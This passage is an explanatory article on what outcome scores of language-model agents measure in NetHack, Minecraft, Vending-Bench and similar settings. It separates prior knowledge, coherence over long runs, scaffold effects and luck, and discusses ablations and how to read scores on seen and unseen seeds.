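# What outcome scores measure in AI agents: prior knowledge, long-run coherence and luck

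## What is mixed together in an outcome score?

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, working in a loop. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks again. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, sets of tasks with a fixed rule for grading. Most benchmarks mark each task pass or fail and report the percentage of passes. Some instead give an outcome score, a number for how far the agent got or how much it earned, which has either no fixed maximum or one that no agent reaches in practice.

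NetHack is one of four settings where outcome scores are common. In this free computer game from 1987, a lone character descends through a dungeon, level by level, to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of moves, and people need years to master it, according to *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a test of language models on six games. Evaluators score an agent by the depth it reached or the points the game awards.

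Minecraft puts the player in a generated landscape and sets no goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, first from wood, then from stone, iron and diamond. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) let an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 explore freely and counted 63 different items that it obtained in 160 rounds of prompting.

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its 2025 test, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles by e-mail and sets prices, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In September 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged about $15,500 over five runs.

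The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which entrants build a model from supplied data and submit predictions. A leaderboard ranks them by accuracy on answers they cannot see. OpenAI's MLE-bench enters agents in past competitions and ranks them among the human entrants. An agent in first place cannot rank any higher, though its accuracy can usually still improve.

Evaluators like such scores because they leave room to measure improvement, whereas a pass-or-fail benchmark stops distinguishing between good models once they pass nearly everything. Models still seem to have plenty of room to improve on the vending machine task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times the leading model's average. A bank balance or dungeon depth can also reflect partial progress. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*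 (2026) points out that pass-or-fail grading can give the same mark to an agent that completes most of a long task but fails at the final step and one that went wrong at the start.

Someone still has to decide what counts as progress, however. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on NetHack's own points and treats them as a sensible proxy for progress, since they rise with depth, kills, gold and knowledge of objects. Paglieri and colleagues rejected the points because human winners score anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million. They instead scored an agent by how often human players who had got equally far went on to win.

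### One death, several causes

An agent that dies on the third level of NetHack is a realistic example, because the best single run in *BALROG* reached that level, though later models may well go deeper.

A NetHack agent can score 3 for several different reasons. It may not have known that rotten food can kill, and eaten some. It may have known the game well and decided to go back upstairs to rest after a hard fight, but lost track of that plan during the next hundred moves. It may have misread the map, mistaken a dead end for a corridor and fought with its back to a wall; Paglieri and colleagues often saw agents end up cornered. Or it may have played sensibly throughout and died because something lethal happened to appear beside the stairs. A NetHack manual would probably have saved the agent that ate rotten food, but it would not have helped the one that was unlucky.

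The first agent lacked prior knowledge, which is what a model learned in training about a game, trade or task before the test began. Minecraft, for example, has tutorials and a large wiki, and *Plancraft* (2024), a test of Minecraft crafting, notes that models may have been trained on them. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of obtaining rotten flesh in Minecraft, for which an agent has to find a zombie, realise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill it. Voyager's GPT-4 already knew that zombies drop it, so a result that looks like discovery is partly recall. Contamination is narrower and means that the training data included the test material itself or its solutions. A model may also have knowledge and not use it, and researchers speak of a knowing-doing gap when a model states a fact correctly if asked but acts against it during play.

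The second agent lost long-run coherence, the ability to keep goals, facts and plans consistent over hundreds or thousands of steps. A related ability is error recovery, which means noticing a mistake or setback and returning to a workable plan. An agent can lack either one without lacking the other. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), one agent assumed its orders had been delivered before they arrived, could not stock the machine, and eventually declared the business closed, although the mistake was small and waiting a day would have fixed it.

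Some failures that seem to be the model's are caused by the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and view of the environment. Many sources call it a harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include the decisions about what the model sees at each step, how to check its output, and when to retry or stop. *BALROG*'s scaffold showed the model only its last 16 observations, so the model could no longer see a warning from 40 moves earlier. For box-pushing puzzles, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) can replace the picture on the screen with a list of coordinates for every box and wall. An agent that misreads the picture may do well with the list. The benchmark's designers can switch this module and a memory module on and off. Removing one part and measuring the change in score is called an ablation.

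Luck is the part of a score due to chance in the environment or in the model's sampling. NetHack uses procedural generation, meaning that an algorithm builds a new map for each run while the rules stay fixed. A number called the seed determines the random choices, and some seeds produce easier games than others. The model usually draws each word partly at random, so it may make a different move in the same position. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports running one model twice, with identical settings, on 15 retail tasks with a simulated customer. The model solved 11 tasks in the first run and 13 in the second.

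### The score as a function

These parts fit into one expression:

S = f(M, K, H, T, ε)

S is the score, M the model, K the knowledge the model can use in this environment, H the scaffold (or harness), T the length of the run, and ε the random draw.

K covers only usable knowledge. A model trained on every NetHack guide has plenty of it in NetHack and hardly any in a game invented last week. Coherence and error recovery do not appear in the brackets because experimenters cannot set them directly. They are behaviors that emerge when a model and a scaffold work together for a long time, so researchers have to study them by changing T or H and observing the effect.

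Zhang and colleagues go further and attribute coherence and recovery to the scaffold alone, arguing that a model remembers nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts back in front of it. That seems too strong. Backlund and Petersson ran every model in the same simple loop with the same memory tools, and average final net worth still ranged from $274 to $2,218. The model clearly affects results under a fixed scaffold, but this spread alone cannot show whether the better models were more coherent or just knew more about retail.

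An effect is a difference in average score when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. For knowledge, with K₁ for usable knowledge and K₀ for none:

effect of K = average of f(M, K₁, H, T, ε) − average of f(M, K₀, H, T, ε)

Both averages are taken over many random draws. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle-physics work, uses "condition" for one complete choice of settings and "trial" for one run of a condition, including the effects of chance. An evaluator compares conditions that differ in a single setting and runs enough trials of each to average out the luck.

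The scaffold is fairly easy to vary on its own, since researchers can swap the software. Knowledge is harder to vary because what a model knows about NetHack is stored in the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, as its English and its general sense that monsters are dangerous. Nobody can remove the NetHack knowledge and leave the rest unchanged. Most designs therefore keep the same model and change the environment so that remembered facts no longer apply.

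Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues disguise the objects in a puzzle about locked doors, where the agent can search for keys one at a time or work out how to build a machine that produces them. Every object gets a new random label in each episode. They tested pronounceable nonsense words, random strings of letters and digits, and single letters, running 40 episodes of each on a Claude Opus model. The model solved the most episodes with single letters (26 of the 40) and made no errors in keeping track of objects. Disguising objects can therefore lower an agent's score because it confuses the labels, as well as because it can no longer use what it knows about the objects.

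Disguising a familiar game can also fail. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reworded tic-tac-toe so that the positions and moves looked different while the underlying game stayed the same, but models frequently identified it from the rules alone. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead kept Minecraft unchanged and removed tasks that depended on rules peculiar to the game. A language model judged which of the 3,382 tasks to remove, leaving 1,497. The scores still reflect any prior knowledge that the judge treated as common sense.

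### Why the parts do not add up

Suppose an evaluator manages all this, and tests one model with and without usable knowledge and with and without memory support from the scaffold. The numbers here are invented:

| | No memory support | Memory support |
|---|---|---|
| No usable knowledge | 20 | 30 |
| Usable knowledge | 30 | 70 |

The share of the improvement due to knowledge has no single value, because the effect of knowledge depends on whether the agent has memory support. Knowledge raises the score from 20 to 30 without support and from 30 to 70 with it. Adding both raises the score by 50 points. An evaluator who adds knowledge first will attribute a fifth of that gain to it, and one who adds knowledge last will attribute four fifths.

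Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. Its size here is 40 − 10 = 30 points. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the settings of the other, which for knowledge is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points. Memory support also has a main effect of 25, so the two sum to 50. This even split is a result of the averaging, since neither factor adds 25 points in any single comparison in the table.

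Patterns like this are what one should expect from long tasks, where several things have to go right in the same run. *Lomekwi* makes the arithmetic explicit:

S = C × R × E + G

Here S is the chance of opening all the doors. C is the chance that the agent gathers the parts of the machine, R the chance that it builds the machine once it has them, E the chance that it succeeds once it has built it, and G the chance that it succeeds by brute search without the machine. Because C, R and E are multiplied together, improving R helps an agent a lot if it usually gathers the parts and hardly at all if it never does. Similarly, in Minecraft, knowing that mining diamond requires an iron pickaxe is little use to an agent that keeps losing track of its iron.

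Interactions between model and scaffold also appear in real measurements. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files. The questions are scored pass or fail, but the same reasoning applies. On the harder of the two levels tested, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by about 6. One scaffold came with a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model, so no single number describes it.

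Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models in this situation. An evaluator can run every model in one fixed scaffold, which gives a clean ranking that holds only for that scaffold. Or the evaluator can use a factorial design, running every model in every scaffold, and split the variance of the scores into parts for the model, the scaffold and their interaction. The design needs its cells filled, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, evaluators cannot separate its general effect from its fit with that benchmark.

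### The designs

Researchers have several ways to change one input at a time, though each leaves some other factor mixed into the score. Some change the environment, some change the scaffold, and others, such as *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), have the agent play the same unfamiliar game repeatedly and compute a learning score, which is the rise in score the agent gains from its earlier attempts.

| Design | What it varies | What it leaves in the score |
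|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated worlds | The seed, and so the map | Knowledge of the rules |
| Surface renaming | Names and descriptions, with the rules unchanged | Knowledge, if the model recognises the game |
| Rule alteration | The rules, so that remembered facts become false | General knowledge, and the cost of overriding old habits |
| Games written to be unknown | The whole game | Experience of similar games |
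| Repeated attempts | The number of earlier tries | Knowledge from before the first try |
| Manual or walkthrough | The information in front of the model | What the model knew already, and skill at using a long text |
| Scaffold swap or ablation | Tools, memory or view of the environment | Prior knowledge, and the fit between model and scaffold |
| Contamination check | Likely exposure to the test's solutions | General expertise in the field |
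| Simple steps over a long run | The length of the run | Knowledge of the trade, and the scaffold's memory |
| Repeated runs | The random draw | Everything except luck |

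## How much do language models know about NetHack, and does it help them play?

Researchers often use NetHack to study the difference between knowing a game and playing it well, because most of what a player needs to know to win is public. A wiki covers the game's monsters, items and strategies, and anyone can read its source code. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) call reading that code to work out how to win "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, a post for the software-testing company Antithesis. If a model's training data covers much of the public web, it probably includes the same material.

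NetHack is hard even with all this information. The dungeon has more than 50 levels, a win takes at least tens of thousands of actions, and death is permanent. A player has to repeatedly recall the right fact at the right moment, and one lapse can end the game. So when an agent plays NetHack badly, lack of knowledge is less likely to be the whole explanation than it would be in an obscure game.

### Turning depth into a percentage

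To work out how often humans who got as far as an agent went on to win, Paglieri and colleagues took a dataset of games played by people. For each game they recorded the dungeon level the player reached, the experience level (the character's rank, which rises mainly with kills) and whether the player won. Then they worked out, for every dungeon level, what share of the players who reached it went on to win, and did the same for every experience level. An agent gets the higher of its two figures:

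progression = max( P(win | d), P(win | x) )

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the agent reached, x is its highest experience level, and P is the share of human players at that level who won. Paglieri and colleagues set the starting position to 0% and a win to 100%. According to Epoch AI, d runs from 1 to 50 and x from 1 to 30.

A progression of 20% does not mean that the agent has finished a fifth of the game or would win one game in five. A person who reaches the tenth level has usually collected armor and gained strength on the way down, but an agent that runs straight for the stairs may arrive weak and get the same credit.

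Taking the higher figure also hides how an agent earned its score. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B practised NetHack using only the game's basic commands, and afterwards averaged 1.94% progression at an average depth of 1.54 levels. Fourteen models without this practice but with better tools averaged nearly the same progression, 1.98%, at an average depth of 2.88. The small model seems to have earned its score mostly by fighting near the entrance.

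NetHack's own points, which Paglieri and colleagues rejected, would have rewarded both routes too.

### Five questions about staying alive

To find out what the models knew, Paglieri and colleagues asked seven of them five questions about NetHack. The questions covered eating rotten food, which can blind or kill the character; eating too much, which can choke the character; climbing the stairs on the first level, which leads out of the dungeon and ends the game immediately; using a wand of invisibility on a monster, which only makes it harder to fight; and praying to an angry god, which brings punishment.

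They graded each model on whether its answer matched the wiki, whether it concluded that a player should avoid the action, and whether it avoided the action in its own games. The wand and the angry god rarely came up in play, which leaves three situations to compare. In the table, "knew" means that the model at least partly reached the right conclusion, and the last column shows its average progression when it played from text alone.

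| Model | Rotten food | Overeating | First staircase | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | knew, ate it | knew, avoided it | knew, left | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o mini | knew, ate it | knew, avoided it | knew, stayed | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | knew, avoided it | did not know, avoided it | did not know, left | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | knew, avoided it | knew, avoided it | did not know, left | 0.31% |
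| Llama 3.1 70B | knew, ate it | did not know, overate | did not know, left | 0.35% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | knew, ate it | did not know, overate | did not know, left | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | knew, ate it | knew, avoided it | knew, left | 0% |

Paglieri and colleagues describe a pronounced knowing-doing gap, and rotten food fits that description well. All seven models concluded that a player should avoid it, and five ate it anyway. The staircase fits less well, since four of the six models that walked out of the dungeon had not concluded that leaving was a mistake. On overeating there is no gap at all in the table: the four models that knew the danger avoided it. (Some agents did choke even though their instructions warned them about overeating, which is a failure of another kind, because the warning was in front of them.)

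Across the three situations, the models had the right conclusion in 14 of 21 cases, but still made the mistake in 7 of those 14. They made it in 6 of the 7 cases where their conclusion was wrong. Knowledge seems to have helped, though far less reliably than one would expect of a person who had just explained the danger. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and some of the mistakes are much easier to avoid than others.

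Five questions cannot show much about how well a model knows NetHack. They cover warnings for beginners and nothing from the middle or end of the game. Their wording also hints at the answers, since asking whether something has "any consequences" makes a cautious reply more likely. Llama 3.2 11B and Gemini 1.5 Flash both got the facts about rotten food wrong and still concluded that a player should avoid it. The questionnaire does show that a model can give a warning when asked and fail to act on it in play, so testing a model's recall is a poor way to estimate K, the knowledge it can use in the environment.

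Some of the gap may come from limited memory rather than a failure to apply knowledge. NetHack does not show how old a corpse is, so a player has to remember when the monster died. An agent that sees only its last 16 observations can know that old corpses are dangerous to eat without knowing that a particular corpse is old.

### Scores near zero, and what came after

The 2024 results are out of date, but they are the reason the questionnaire attracted so much attention. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did best, with an average progression of 1.57% over five seeds. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next among agents playing from text, with 0.58%. Seven of the thirteen models scored exactly zero, meaning that in five games they never got below the first dungeon level or gained an experience level.

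Scores this low cannot be used to tell whether knowledge helps. GPT-4o got none of the five answers wrong and averaged 0.37%, while Llama 3.1 70B got two wrong and averaged 0.35%. GPT-4o's standard error, the usual measure of how far an average might be off, was also 0.37. Over five games, the standard error equals the average only when four games score zero, so GPT-4o's whole average came from one game. By the same arithmetic, the best single game in the study, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, scored about 2.4%.

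Two years later, the best games scored far higher. *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* (Kenny, 2026) describes Glyphbox, a scaffold that a hobbyist player built to see how far current models could get. Glyphbox supplies ready-made functions for finding a path and exploring, drops old observations from view and lets the model keep notes. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 12.56% with Glyphbox in the best of 37 games. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 20.61% in the best of five games on *BALROG*'s public leaderboard, where the standard agent still sees 16 observations and has no tools.

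The best result in a single game rose from about 2.4% to 20.61% with much the same scaffold, so most of the improvement must have come from the models. The comparison does not show what improved in them. The NetHack wiki was as public in 2024 as in 2026, so better play is a likelier cause than access to more information about the game, but newer models may also remember more of what they read.

### Was the agent unable to see or steer?

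One explanation for the low scores is that models knew what to do but could not carry it out. NetHack draws its map in typed characters, and a player moving one square at a time must read that map correctly thousands of times. Tests that showed the models a picture instead were largely inconclusive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 0.58% to 1.16% and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.37%, but the errors on these figures are about as large as the differences.

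*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* offers a much better test. It introduces CodeHack, a library of 78 small programs, or skills, for common tasks such as exploring a level, fighting at close range or picking up armor. The agent calls a skill by name, and the program makes the individual moves. The study ran 14 models with basic commands only, with skills only, and with both. The observations, the instructions and the software's memory of the map stayed the same, so only the available actions changed.

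| Average over 14 models | Basic commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| NetHack's own points | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |

Skills nearly tripled progression. In the same games, points rose almost fourfold and depth by a factor of 2.4, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them. Agents with skills also called the model about a fifth as often, which gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

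The researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5 on MiniHack, a set of short tasks that use NetHack's rules. Skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points over seven tasks. With skills, GPT-5 almost always succeeded on the tasks that only require finding a way through corridors. These tasks need hardly any knowledge of NetHack, so failing them with basic commands suggests trouble with steering. On the hardest task, which also requires fighting and using the right items, its success rate rose from zero to 25%.

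The gain should not be credited entirely to easier steering, however, because the library also supplies some knowledge of the game. A program called "emergency escape" contains its author's judgment about how to get out of trouble.

The model still has to use its own knowledge when the library has no skill for a situation. In one game GPT-5 was caught in a vault, where a guard demands that the intruder drop any gold. CodeHack had no skill for dropping gold. After several useless calls, the agent went back to basic commands, dropped the gold, walked out along the corridor and resumed exploring. The agent responded correctly, although the guard's demand was a strong hint.

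The interface may have mattered even more for older agents. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, from ICLR Blogposts, points out that agents in research setups without a text interface see the game's menus only in part or not at all, and cannot easily tell whether a menu is open. Language models usually play from text, so this problem explains little about their scores.

### Was it unable to plan or remember?

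Paglieri and colleagues also blame weak long-term planning. Part of their evidence is the low NetHack score, but using it to explain the same score is circular. Their better evidence comes from Boxoban, a set of puzzles in which the player pushes four boulders onto four marked squares. A careless push can make a puzzle impossible, and solving one requires no knowledge from the wiki. No model solved any of them, although misreading the map would produce the same result.

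Fox and colleagues come closer to testing memory. They had a coding agent, a model that can write files and run programs, play through *BALROG*'s interface. In one version, the agent had only the notes it chose to write. In the other, the software also logged every observation, action and outcome, and the agent could search the log with code. Each agent played five games in a row on the same seed, and they tracked its best score so far. That score can't fall as games accumulate, but this is true of both versions, so the comparison between them is fair.

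The log made only a modest difference in the first game. By the fifth game, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, over ten such series. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The best first game with the log scored 25.66%, and the best game in any series scored 40.8%.

The log did not help much in the first game of a series, at least for an agent that could already keep notes. This suggests that agents were not failing mainly because they forgot what happened earlier in the same game. The later gains could come from general lessons, such as what killed the character last time, or from facts about that particular dungeon, since every game in a series used the same seed. Gains from dungeon facts would reflect new knowledge and would be little evidence of how well the agent plans.

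### Would more knowledge have helped?

Hand-written bots contain far less information about NetHack than language models do, but they apply every rule they have, every time. They finished ahead of trained neural networks in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and in 2024 Paglieri and colleagues still regarded a hand-coded program as the best NetHack agent of any kind, including language models. Reliably applying a few facts apparently helped more than knowing many, though the bots also had the advantage of software that read the game's state directly.

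Practice has a similar effect on small models. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trained Qwen-3.5-4B by having it play with skills, rewarding it for increases in the game's points. Its progression rose from 1.49% to 4.36%, more than double the average of the 14 models that had not practised, several of them much larger. Another version first imitated 1,024 games played by a bigger model and reached 5.25%. Qwen-3.5-4B probably started with no more knowledge of NetHack than GPT-5, but playing can teach facts as well as habits, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

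The strongest result so far came from an agent that could consult reference material, including the game's source code. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter, on a public server. It wrote its own scaffold, including programs for the tedious parts of play and files that served as memory. It came close to winning on its first attempt and won on its third.

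In January, Kenny believed that winning would require a person to design the scaffold meticulously. By September, Kenny had neither written nor read any of Astra's code.

The same model's best score on *BALROG*'s leaderboard had been 20.61%. The scaffold, the reference material, the dungeon and possibly the type of character all changed between that game and the win. The win shows that a language model can use its knowledge of NetHack over a whole game, which the 2024 results gave good reason to doubt. It doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from training. To measure how much came from the book, someone would have to run Astra's scaffold many times with access to the book and many times without it.

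Ryan and colleagues are less impressed by the wins so far, by bots or AI, and attribute them to narrow escapes on lucky seeds with roles that suit beginners. One bot won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, which took close knowledge of the program but very little of what players would call skill. Ryan and colleagues' own system searches for a sequence of moves that wins a given dungeon, and finds one within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. This is easier than Astra's task because a search can learn what is fatal by trying it, while an agent with one life has to know beforehand.

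## What does a randomly generated world control for?

NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, so nobody can win by copying an earlier winner's moves. Testing an agent in a dungeon that did not exist when its training ended therefore removes only one kind of prior knowledge from its outcome score, and in NetHack this is probably the less useful kind.

### One game, two seeds

*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020), which presents the software most researchers use to run NetHack, describes what changes when an agent plays again on a different seed. Each level has new rooms and corridors. The Oracle, a landmark in the upper dungeon, and the entrance to a side branch called the Gnomish Mines may move to other levels. The agent meets different monsters and finds different items. The colors of potions also change meaning, so the pink potion that healed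 in the first game may blind in the second.

Much more stays the same across seeds, including the properties of the 580 or so types of monster and 450 types of item. The game always ends with five very hard levels. The player always has to get past Medusa on the way down, whose gaze kills instantly, and a towel over the eyes or a well-aimed mirror works against her on any seed. Luring a group of monsters into a corridor to fight them one at a time is a good tactic in every dungeon.

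A model can have two kinds of knowledge about a generated game. Instance memory is knowledge of one particular level, such as where its staircase is. Rule knowledge is knowledge of what holds on all levels. A new seed makes instance memory useless, but the model can still use all of its rule knowledge. Küttler and colleagues point out that the NetHack wiki has to give general advice, "not a step-by-step guide", because the dungeons are random. A model can learn this kind of advice from the web and apply it on a new seed.

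Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more formally in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*. They define an environment as a set of executable rules, and a task within it as a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success. By that definition, a new dungeon is a new task in the same environment.

Other generated games split in the same way:

| Game | What the seed changes | What stays fixed |
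|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Maps, monsters and items met, appearance of unidentified items | Properties of monsters and items, overall shape of the dungeon |
| MiniHack | Whatever the designer's level file leaves open | NetHack's rules, and any part of the map written into the file |
| Crafter | Terrain, and the positions of resources and creatures | Recipes, survival needs and the 22 achievements |
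| TextWorld | Rooms, objects, quests and wording | Everyday logic: keys open locks, food can be cooked |

Games differ in how many rules there are to know. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, partly as a contrast to NetHack. NetHack requires players to know many facts about items, whereas Crafter builds varied worlds from a few simple rules.

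Remembering even a few rules can give a model an advantage, though. *SmartPlay* (2023), an earlier test of language models on games, gave them a manual for Crafter but notes that it left out some quantities, such as the eight stones needed for a furnace. An agent would have to find these by trial, but they are the same in every Crafter world, so a model that remembers them from the game's public code can skip the trials on any seed.

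### Is BALROG hard to solve by memorization?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that their benchmark is hard to solve by simple memorization, because an algorithm generates all six of its games and an agent is unlikely to meet the same instance twice. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that generated environments prevent test-set leakage.

Random generation in NetHack and Crafter keeps a model from relying on its memory of a particular world. A model that has read many transcripts of finished games still won't know where the stairs are in the next one. This is an advantage over a fixed list of questions, whose answers can leak onto the web and into training data.

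The claim does not cover knowledge of the rules. Paglieri and colleagues do not treat their models as ignorant of the rules, since the knowing-doing gap they found in NetHack presupposes that the models already knew something about the game.

Not every instance in the benchmark is new. Its version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* has a list of 40 puzzles, each run on five seeds. Its Boxoban puzzles come from MiniHack, a tool for building NetHack tasks, which imported them from a public collection (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021, *MiniHack the Planet*). No model solved a Boxoban puzzle in 2024, so memory cannot have raised those scores. A high score from a later model would be more suspect, because its training data could include the levels and their solutions.

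### Training on some levels, testing on others

The worry about memorized levels is older than language-model agents and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For years researchers trained and tested such programs on the same Atari games. These games run almost identically each time, so a program could do well by approximately memorizing a sequence of moves.

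Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem with a game of their own, CoinRun, in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. The seed alone determines each level. They trained one agent on 100 levels, another on 500, and so on up to 16,000, and a last one on an unlimited supply. Then they tested each agent both on levels from its own training set and on levels it had never met, and repeated the whole experiment five times. These are the results for the better of two standard network designs:

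| Levels in training | Solved, levels seen in training | Solved, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The first agent fails a third of the levels it has not practiced on, but an evaluator who looked only at the middle column would think it was the best of the five.

The Procgen benchmark extended this design to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommended training on 500 levels of each game and testing on the full range. Agents memorized small training sets in almost every game, and some games took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a further experiment, agents that always met the levels in the same order, as in an Atari game,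 became competent at the first several and appeared to be learning to play. When the levels came in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Küttler and colleagues ran the same kind of test on NetHack, with 100 held-out seeds. The gap between training and held-out scores was narrow for agents trained on at least 1,000 seeds.

These agents started with no knowledge of a game and learned it only from levels the experimenters chose, so the experimenters knew for certain which levels were unseen. A language model has already read about the game, and nobody outside the company that trained it has a list of the levels it has seen. The old design still measures memory of specific levels if an evaluator can find out which seeds a model has seen, but it was never meant to measure what a player might learn from a wiki.

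### Reading a gap between seen and unseen seeds

Suppose three agents play many games on two sets of NetHack seeds, and only agent A has practiced on the first set. The scores are invented:

| Agent | First set | Second set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, practiced on the first set | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| B, has read the whole wiki | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, has read nothing about NetHack | 30 | 30 | 0 |

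The 15-point difference shows only that about that much of agent A's score on the first set came from remembering those dungeons. A's other 25 points may also depend on prior knowledge, since practice on the first set may have taught it rules that help on the second.

Agents B and C both have a difference of zero, but B got its 30 points with extensive rule knowledge and C got its 30 with none. C must be better at something else, perhaps planning. Comparing scores between seeds can't distinguish the two agents, because the wiki helps B equally on both sets.

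The first set might also just be easier. Agent C can serve as a check on this, because it has practiced on neither set. If C had scored 35 on the first set and 30 on the second, about 5 of A's 15 points would reflect easier dungeons, which leaves 10 for memory:

memory effect = (A on first set − A on second set) − (C on first set − C on second set)

This assumes that easier dungeons help both agents equally, which is doubtful if one of them is much stronger. A small gap can also be misleading when scores are low. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that in some Procgen games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both seen and unseen levels. Language models that score near zero in NetHack would also show almost no gap, however much they remembered about the game.

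### Choices that weaken the control

A generator can supply billions of dungeons, but an evaluator may use only one of them. Rogue-bench tests language models on Rogue, an ancestor of NetHack, with a ten-minute limit and a score based on the gold collected. Its *Leaderboard* page, marked as a work in progress, ranks five small language models and an old bot called Rog-O-Matic by their best of five runs, all of which use seed 0.

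The language models did very badly. Of their 25 runs, 11 scored anything at all, and 10 of those 11 ended with exactly 6 pieces of gold, worth 5 points. Four different models had a run like this, so they had probably all walked to the same pile. If seed 0 had put that pile behind a hidden door, three of the four might have finished with nothing. Five runs on one seed average out the chance in the model's choices, but they do nothing about the chance that this dungeon suits one model better than another. (Giving all models the same seeds is a good way to reduce noise, as long as there are many seeds.)

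Using a single fixed seed also makes instance memory possible again. Nothing suggests that these models remembered seed 0, and their scores would be hard to explain if they had. But the project publishes its result folders, so a later model's training data could include records of earlier games in that dungeon. Fox and colleagues ran a five-game series, and a sixth game on a fresh seed would have helped show how much of the improvement came from knowing the dungeon.

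Publishing the seeds in advance has nearly the same effect as using only one seed. In Crafter, a single integer determines all the randomness and the game's code is free to download, so anyone who knows the integer can generate the world beforehand and look for the diamonds. For NetHack, Küttler and colleagues asked researchers to report an average over 1,000 games on random, previously unseen seeds, and banned both reloading a saved game and manipulating the random number generator. Few people testing large language models could afford 1,000 games of NetHack. Drawing fresh seeds for each evaluation and publishing them afterwards adds no cost, but scores from different months then come from different dungeons.

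Some generators vary too little for a new seed to matter much. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a MiniHack task in which the agent has to find a wand, kill a Minotaur with it and eat an apple at the center of a labyrinth. The walls, starting point, apple and Minotaur are the same every time, and only the wand's location changes. An agent that had memorized this labyrinth would have most of what it needs on any seed. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a generator of text adventures for training and testing agents, can vary far more, including the vocabulary. But *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) describes a competition that used it to produce 5,000 variations of a single cooking game, split into training, development and test sets. An agent trained on the training set would meet new kitchens in the test set, but it would already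 know how the game works.

A model that trained on the generator itself is the hardest case to detect. The CoinRun agent with unlimited training levels practiced on about two million of them. It solved 98.3% of unseen levels, as high a rate as on its training levels, yet its whole ability came from practice at that one game.

Developers now train language models on generated environments in much the same way. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 3,300 environments for training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The evaluation used held-out environments from the three families seen in training and from eight unseen families. A held-out environment from a familiar family is new in the way that a fresh NetHack dungeon is. The unseen families are a stricter test. An evaluator who does not know what a model was trained on cannot tell which of the two tests a public generator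 provides.

### Generators that vary the rules

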